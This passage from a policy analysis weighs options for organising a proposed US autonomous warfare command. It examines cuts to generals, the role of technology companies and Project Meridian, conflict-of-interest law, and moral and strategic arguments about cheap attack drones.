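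Britain has so far kept its drones with the Army, Navy and Air Force. Its 2025 Strategic Defence Review recommended a centre of expertise for uncrewed systems, which the three services would continue to operate. This avoids creating another headquarters. But Britain isn't fighting a large war, so its approach has no combat record to compare with Ukraine's.

Ukraine in 2023 is a more useful example of spreading drones across brigades. Units inside the brigades invented many of the tactics that the branch later used, often with drones that volunteers had paid for. But their equipment was incompatible and their supplies were very uneven. OSW cites an estimate that a brigade used several hundred first-person-view drones a month when it needed about 2,500. A central organisation could have helped most with supply and common standards.

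### Other ways to organise it

The unmanned systems portfolio manager's office already handles supply and standards for most drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar* notes that Hegseth created this office about three weeks after the Senate committee proposed a command. He could have kept the office without adding a command.

The main gap would be in training and tactics, since Hegseth's memo bars the manager from directing forces in operations. Autonomy Global would leave that work to the Joint Staff, the services' laboratories and temporary joint task forces, which the Pentagon can change or close as the technology develops. The Pentagon already has one such task force, the former DAWG. Together with the portfolio manager, it could do much of what Hegseth wants from AutoWarCom.

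Nobody knows how well this would have worked, because Hegseth announced the command before the buying office had had time to fail.

The sub-unified command that Hegseth promised in April would have gone a little further. The legal analysis *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) suggests that Special Operations Command would be the natural parent for a command that both develops and deploys drones. But Special Operations Command can buy only equipment specific to special operations, which would be awkward for an organisation meant to supply ordinary infantry.

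The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposes a much bigger change. It wants a Digital Command that would take over Cyber Command's job and add electronic warfare and information operations, according to *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command* (Waterman, 2025). A new service, the Digital Warfare Corps, would supply its people. A second new command would develop ideas for future wars, eventually with 1% of US defence spending, or roughly $10 billion a year at current levels.

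James Ryseff, one of the plan's lead authors, compared sensors, AI and autonomy to gears that turn one another. The jammed reconnaissance drone shows why the plan is attractive. Under the plan, the people who understand the enemy's jammer, those who write the drone's software and those who control its data link would all belong to one organisation. AutoWarCom would be responsible for the drone but would still have to ask other organisations about the jamming.

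The proposal would also be far harder to carry out, because Congress would have to create a service and change the law that requires Cyber Command. The reorganisation would disrupt the cyber teams, whose commander only got control of their budget in 2024.

| Option | What it would mainly improve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio manager alone | Scattered purchases and incompatible parts | Joint training and tactics |
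| Portfolio manager with a joint task force | Purchases, and some training and tactics | No permanent senior advocate |
| Sub-unified command | Training and tactics, at a lower rank | Its head would reach the defence secretary through another commander |
| AutoWarCom | Training, tactics and senior attention | Overlap with the services, regional commands and portfolio manager |
| Digital Command | Links between drones, data and jamming | Years of legislation and reorganisation |

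The second option looks like the best to try first, because it uses existing organisations and the Pentagon could easily reverse it. The strongest reason to go straight to a command is that temporary bodies have not lasted long. Replicator lasted about two years under its own name and DAWG less than one, and officers may hesitate to risk their careers on whatever comes next.

### One more four-star post, 160 fewer generals

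In the speech that announced AutoWarCom, Hegseth also told the services to cut 20% of their generals and admirals by 1 January 2027. This would eliminate about 160 of roughly 800 such posts, twice as many as he ordered cut in 2025.

The earlier order sought deeper cuts at the top rank. In May 2025 Hegseth called for cutting at least 20% of active-duty four-star posts, according to Air University's *This Week in DOD*. The military had 44 four-star officers at the time, Fox News reported in *Hegseth orders sweeping Army transformation as China threat looms*, so a 20% cut would remove about nine. Fox also reported that Hegseth said he would move resources from "bloated headquarters elements" to fighting units.

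Logan told Responsible Statecraft that "another place to park a four-star and his buddies" would contradict this aim. A large joint headquarters needs a deputy commander and several generals to run its main departments, and the service components need leaders too. But if AutoWarCom required 15 generals and admirals altogether, it would offset less than a tenth of the reduction.

The overlap in work is a more serious problem. Hegseth has argued that there are too many headquarters between him and the troops, and a year ago his department was considering how to merge them. One proposal, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), would have cut the combatant commands to six and put Special Operations, Space and Cyber Commands under a new Global Command. Chuck Hagel, a former defence secretary, warned that merging too many commands could make it harder to deal with problems early. A drone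 headquarters would have fitted into the proposal as a fourth command under Global Command, without needing its own four-star officer.

Senate Democrats mostly object to how Hegseth is choosing the cuts. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said such decisions should rest on "facts and analysis and not arbitrary percentages" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a former Navy pilot, accused Hegseth after the Quantico speech of "purging a generation of great leaders". Both men will be in the new Senate majority when it considers who should command AutoWarCom.

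Cutting generals while adding a command can be justified, but Hegseth would have to explain which existing work AutoWarCom replaces and which headquarters can shrink as a result. He has not published a list of either. The services are supposed to finish the cuts on 1 January, six days before the Pentagon is due to send Trump its choice for the new four-star post.

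## Technology companies and the charge that they steer the plan

Some critics think AutoWarCom would benefit the companies that sell drones more than the troops who use them. They are suspicious partly because Hegseth put the founders of two large defence contractors in charge of Project Meridian, the study of future warfare he announced in the same speech.

The defence journalist Sharon Weinberger calls the new relationship between technology companies and the military a "Pentagon-Silicon Complex". She adapted the phrase from President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the "military-industrial complex", according to Wright's *Beware the Rise of the ‘Pentagon-Silicon Complex’* (2026). Weinberger wrote her book about the whole industry, *Valley of Death*, before Hegseth announced AutoWarCom. Nick Turse of The Intercept attacked the command itself.

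Weinberger's argument, as Wright describes it, goes roughly like this:

1. Older contractors often designed weapons together with the government, which ended up owning them. The newer companies own what they build and can control how customers use it.
2. The military already depends on some of these companies. The Air Force, for example, relies largely on SpaceX's rockets.
3. The executives have strong opinions about politics, including which enemies the United States should fight.
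4. They have won over investors with a vision of future war that is mostly untested in combat.

She concludes that a few executives are gaining power over national security that the government used to hold. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, charges that AutoWarCom's buying powers were designed to thwart oversight and that Meridian lets weapons sellers plan the military's future.

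### Who controls a weapon after the sale

Weinberger slightly overstates the contrast between old and new companies. Wright gives the example of the F-22 fighter, which the Pentagon could send to bomb Afghanistan without asking Lockheed Martin. But Lockheed Martin kept the rights to much of the technical data for a later fighter, the F-35. Frank Kendall, President Biden's Air Force secretary, complained in 2023 that this left the government dependent on the company for maintenance and upgrades.

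Still, a company that sells a service has more power over its use in war than one that sells equipment. Lockheed Martin can't stop an F-35 from taking off by refusing a request. But in 2022 Elon Musk refused to switch on SpaceX's Starlink satellite network as far as Sevastopol, in Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with sea drones. He said later that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

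AutoWarCom's drones would fall somewhere between a fighter and a satellite service in how much they depend on the manufacturer after purchase. A quadcopter in an Army warehouse will fly whether or not its manufacturer approves of the mission. But Hegseth wants drones that change every few weeks, and if only the manufacturer can rewrite the software, the company can charge a high price for the next update or refuse to write it. So Weinberger's worry applies more to this command than to one whose weapons change slowly.

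The Pentagon can reduce the risk by buying the rights to designs and by making drones accept software from more than one company. It has already paid a second company, Machina, to show that it can build LUCAS, which SpektreWorks designed. The government can also retaliate against a supplier, as it did when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can still say no to the Pentagon, but that the consequences can be serious. *The Pentagon-Silicon Complex and the Rise of the Neo-Primes*, a podcast episode (Weinberger and Panter, 2026), discusses the Pentagon's disputes with Anthropic and SpaceX.

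### Who gets the money

The older contractors still receive far more money than the newer ones. William Hartung and Stephen Semler calculated in 2025 that five companies (Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman) received $771 billion in Pentagon contracts from 2020 to 2024. That is about $154 billion a year, roughly a third of everything the Pentagon paid contractors. Drone Dominance costs $1.1 billion over 18 months, less than 1% of what those five companies received in an average year.

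Supporters of the newcomers can fairly reply that the old companies were entrenched. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) describes a dinner in autumn 1993, since nicknamed "the Last Supper", to which the Pentagon invited about two dozen defence executives. William Perry, then the deputy defence secretary, warned them that budgets would shrink and many of their companies would not survive. In the wave of mergers that followed, 51 large aerospace and defence contractors became five, by the Pentagon's count.

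Since then, new companies have won some important contests. Anduril, which Palmer Luckey founded in 2017, and General Atomics beat Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for the Air Force's robot wingmen, according to Consortium News' *Droning the Pentagon* (2025). This was only a partial win for Silicon Valley, because General Atomics dates from the 1950s and makes the Reaper drone. The Pentagon's portfolio manager is also not responsible for the wingmen, so AutoWarCom may have little to do with them.

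Anduril has also sold smaller drones. According to OpEdNews, the Pentagon began buying its Altius-600 for Ukraine in February 2023, and the Army later chose its Ghost-X for reconnaissance. The performance of Anduril's drones in Ukraine supports some of Weinberger's scepticism. Wright noted that The Wall Street Journal found technical faults in many of them, which caused setbacks and safety concerns.

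Investors are betting on much larger sales. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting software, was worth about $455 billion in early October, Wright reported, although its revenue is a fraction of Lockheed Martin's. Weinberger told him that Palantir's valuation was tied to its "narrative". A high share price gives a company money and attention, but it doesn't show that the company influences AutoWarCom.

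AutoWarCom would need small attack drones in the largest numbers, and the leading companies in that market, including Skycutter and Neros, are much less famous. The Pentagon chose them through test flights and published the rankings, which would make it hard to favor a well-connected company with a bad product.

Competition among many small makers should also lower prices, which is one aim of Drone Dominance, but each round is supposed to have fewer winners. If the last few companies have the only large factories and the only reliable supplies of non-Chinese motors, the Pentagon will have less power to bargain with them. Weinberger expects some of the new firms to become the next "primes", the contractors that hold the Pentagon's biggest contracts.

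Reason's *The Pentagon is eating Silicon Valley* (2026) argues that military spending is drawing technology companies away from ordinary consumers and towards government contracts. If so, the companies are adapting to the Pentagon's demands as well as shaping them.

Hegseth has not chosen the new companies over the old ones. At Quantico he said the military needed both expensive missiles, which he compared to bolts of lightning, and masses of cheap drones, which he compared to "steady wind and rain".

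### Project Meridian

Hegseth named Musk, Luckey and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House of Representatives, to lead Project Meridian. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is to help run the study, according to *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026). Michael said in December 2025 that he would like to see "five more Andurils and Palantirs and SpaceXs".

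The study is supposed to identify where the United States will have to fight and what capabilities it will need there. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Project Meridian* that the study's scope runs "from subterranean depths to the cislunar frontier", where "cislunar" means between the Earth and the Moon. Hegseth said he did not want new policy documents from the study. The leaders have 120 days, until 28 January 2027, and the Pentagon plans both a public presentation and a classified report.

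Two of the three have companies that sell to the Pentagon:

| Leader | Company | What it sells to the military | Overlap with AutoWarCom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | Rocket launches and satellite communications | Long-range drones need satellite links |
| Palmer Luckey | Anduril | Jammers, interceptors, rocket motors and robot wingmen | Drones and defences against them |
| Newt Gingrich | No weapons company | | None apparent |

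McQue and Bowman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* that SpaceX and Anduril could benefit from the study's recommendations. Luckey's interest is closer than Musk's to AutoWarCom's work because Anduril makes the Roadrunner, one of the American forces' drone interceptors. The Pentagon sought $14.4 billion this year to defend its sites against drones.

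Waldman (2026), in *“Project Meridian” is the stuff of satire*, made the same complaint about Luckey, saying he wants American defence to move in a direction that benefits him financially. But Waldman conceded that much of Luckey's case is right. The F-35 programme will cost nearly $2 trillion over its lifetime, and drones will matter in future wars. Luckey's advice can be good even if he profits from it, but his financial interest will make it harder for Hegseth to tell when it is bad.

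Meridian cannot have designed AutoWarCom, because the planning began too early. Hegseth promised a smaller drone command in April, and the Senate committee proposed a full one in June. Before Meridian reports, Project Agincourt is also due to discuss the command's powers with Congress and propose a commander. Musk or Luckey may have lobbied for the command privately, but neither Turse nor Waldman offers evidence of it. The study could have more effect on what AutoWarCom buys once the command opens.

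### What the ethics rules would require

A federal criminal law bars government employees from working on a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances or those of their company. It also covers "special government employees", temporary advisers who may work up to 130 days a year. The White House gave Musk this status in 2025 for his work on the Department of Government Efficiency, and said he would excuse himself if he came across a conflict. Such advisers usually disclose their finances confidentially, so the public depends on government lawyers to find conflicts of interest.

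The law is weakest where a study like Meridian does most of its work. Suppose the three leaders are discussing drones:

- They consider whether future wars will need more machines and fewer soldiers. This is broad policy, and the law probably lets Luckey take part.
- They consider whether the Pentagon should double its spending on drone interceptors. Only a small group of companies makes them, so lawyers might tell him to leave the room.
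- They consider whether to order more Roadrunners. He would clearly have to leave, unless he had a waiver.

Luckey could do Anduril a lot of good in the first discussion without breaking the law, because a general finding that autonomous weapons are the future of warfare would help the company make sales for years.

A separate law requires many outside advisory groups to have balanced membership and open their meetings to the public, except when they discuss secrets. A group with two weapons suppliers among its three leaders might have trouble meeting the balance requirement.

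It is unclear how the Pentagon has applied either law. Turse found little in the four-paragraph memo that set up Meridian beyond an instruction to "dominate" new ways of fighting. Hegseth could partly clarify this by stating whether the three men are special government employees and which subjects they must avoid. The public can ask for copies of any waivers he has granted under the criminal law.

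### People who have worked on both sides

Several officials with power over drone purchases came from finance or technology. West was an energy trader, Metz was a venture capitalist, and Emil Michael was a senior executive at Uber. Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, co-founded Cerberus, an investment firm that has owned defence companies. Michael Obadal moved from Anduril to become under secretary of the Army in 2025.

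Technology executives have also joined the military part-time. In June 2025 the Army swore in four of them as reserve lieutenant colonels in a unit called Detachment 201, according to The New American's *Detachment 201* (2025). The four included the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta and the chief product officer of OpenAI.

Congress has its own links with the industry. Mecklin (2026), in *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition*, traced connections between the two armed services committees and more than 100 contractors, consultants and lobbyists. The Senate committee wrote the first detailed plan for a drone command. But its staff attributed the idea to Ukraine's drone branch, and these connections do not prove that a company asked for the provision.

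The Pentagon needs people who understand software and factories. Kathleen Hicks, who led Replicator, had Pentagon experience and no drone company, and the program still delivered only hundreds of drones by its deadline. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* criticised her for her faith in technology and in the industry's ability to deliver quickly. She wanted cheap drones to counter China, which is evidence against the idea that Silicon Valley alone persuaded the Pentagon to want them.

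In *An AI Hell on Earth?*, Hartung considers money the main reason for the rush towards automated warfare. Companies want the sales, but generals and politicians can have military reasons for buying the same drones, so the profit motive does not show whether they are worth buying.

### The moral objection to cheap weapons

Critics object that the phrase "affordable attrition" leaves out the people the machines kill. They also argue that leaders should not be able to fight at little risk to their own side, because voters ask whether a war is worth it when their own soldiers might die.

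In April a human rights expert argued that a military cannot protect civilians properly if it cares only about being as lethal as possible, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* (2026). The expert was responding to Hegseth's general remarks about lethality, and wanted people to keep meaningful control over autonomous weapons. That objection is separate from the one about cheapness, since a piloted quadcopter is cheap but not autonomous, and an autonomous weapon can cost millions.

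The usual moral reply is that commanders owe their own soldiers protection. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that if a mission is just and a drone can do it equally well, it is wrong to risk a person instead. This is hard to dispute for a robot that clears a minefield. It is a weaker reply to the critics' point about voters, because the critics doubt that leaders will keep choosing just missions once soldiers are no longer at risk.

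Drones also don't remove as many people from war as their supporters suggest. A single Reaper needed more than 180 people to keep it running, according to *Keeping the Drone Swarm Alive* by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The admission is notable because a16z has invested in Anduril and wants the military to buy more autonomous weapons. Most of those people worked far from the fighting, so they were safer than a fighter pilot, but quadcopter crews in Ukraine are within range of enemy drones.

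### Do they make wars easier to start, or longer?

The evidence on these factual questions is mixed. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that machine wars will be easier to start, harder to finish and just as messy for civilians. It bases this prediction on history and on fear, honour and interest, the motives the Greek historian Thucydides used to explain why states fight. This reasoning makes the prediction plausible but doesn't measure how much difference cheap drones make.

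*Wargame of Drones* (2022), by Erik Lin-Greenberg, tested part of the idea using war games with national security professionals. Players were more willing to send drones on risky missions, but they also retaliated less when the other side shot one down. Similarly, after Iran destroyed a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a strike that he had been told might kill 150 people, saying that many deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. So drones may cause more small clashes but make each one less likely to escalate.

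The 2026 war with Iran is poor evidence for the claim that cheap drones make leaders more willing to attack. American forces had few LUCAS drones when the war began and relied mostly on older weapons. Iran's cheap drones killed American troops, adding to the losses of the side that had started the war.

The claim that cheap weapons lead to more strikes has better support. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) applies Jevons's paradox, named after an economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If a strike that cost $2 million now costs $70,000, a commander may attack targets he would once have ignored. Total spending would fall unless he ordered more than about 28 times as many strikes, but even three times as many could kill more people.

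Davis also used Lanchester's laws, equations from the First World War, to explain why armies want numbers. Under one of them, a force's strength is the quality of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. A side with 100 drones facing 200 would need drones four times as good to match them. The law assumes that every drone can reach and attack any of the enemy's, which jamming often prevents. But where the law roughly holds, doubling the number of drones is cheaper than quadrupling their quality. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side has to keep buying to stay level.

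Buying more drones can also prolong a war. Cheap drones probably did so in Ukraine by helping it hold its front when it was short of shells and soldiers. Without them, it might have lost ground faster or had to accept a worse peace. Most Ukrainians would not see this as a fault, because the alternative was a Russian victory. Prolonging a war would be harder to defend if the United States had started it and could not finish it.

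### Which criticisms are about this command

Most of these arguments would apply equally if Hegseth had never proposed AutoWarCom. Executives have moved between contractors and the Pentagon for generations, and the Army could buy attack drones for an unjust war without a twelfth combatant command. Even Meridian's conflicts of interest concern a separate project.

Turse's charge about oversight is specific to AutoWarCom, but he overstates it. The Senate's version would cap the command's own contracts at $20 million each, put drone spending in a separate budget category and require a yearly report. Those provisions would make some spending easier to follow. Turse will have a stronger case if Congress does not pass them and Hegseth delegates the powers himself.

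The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the Pentagon often hides even basic information about its AI systems from Congress and the public. It also says that companies' ownership of the software may keep the Pentagon itself from getting the data it needs to check those systems. AutoWarCom would be unusually exposed to this problem because it is meant to accept new software constantly.

Project Agincourt's way of buying adds another risk. If a manufacturer's engineers work beside an Army company, they will learn what it needs before their competitors do, and may help write a requirement that only their drone can meet. When a radio is jammed, an engineer might honestly recommend his own firm's replacement because it is the only one he knows well. The Pentagon could let him help diagnose the jamming but have someone else choose the radio, and share the diagnosis with every manufacturer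 that wants to compete. That would slow each purchase, perhaps by a few days, and West and Strasiser have said they will judge themselves by speed.
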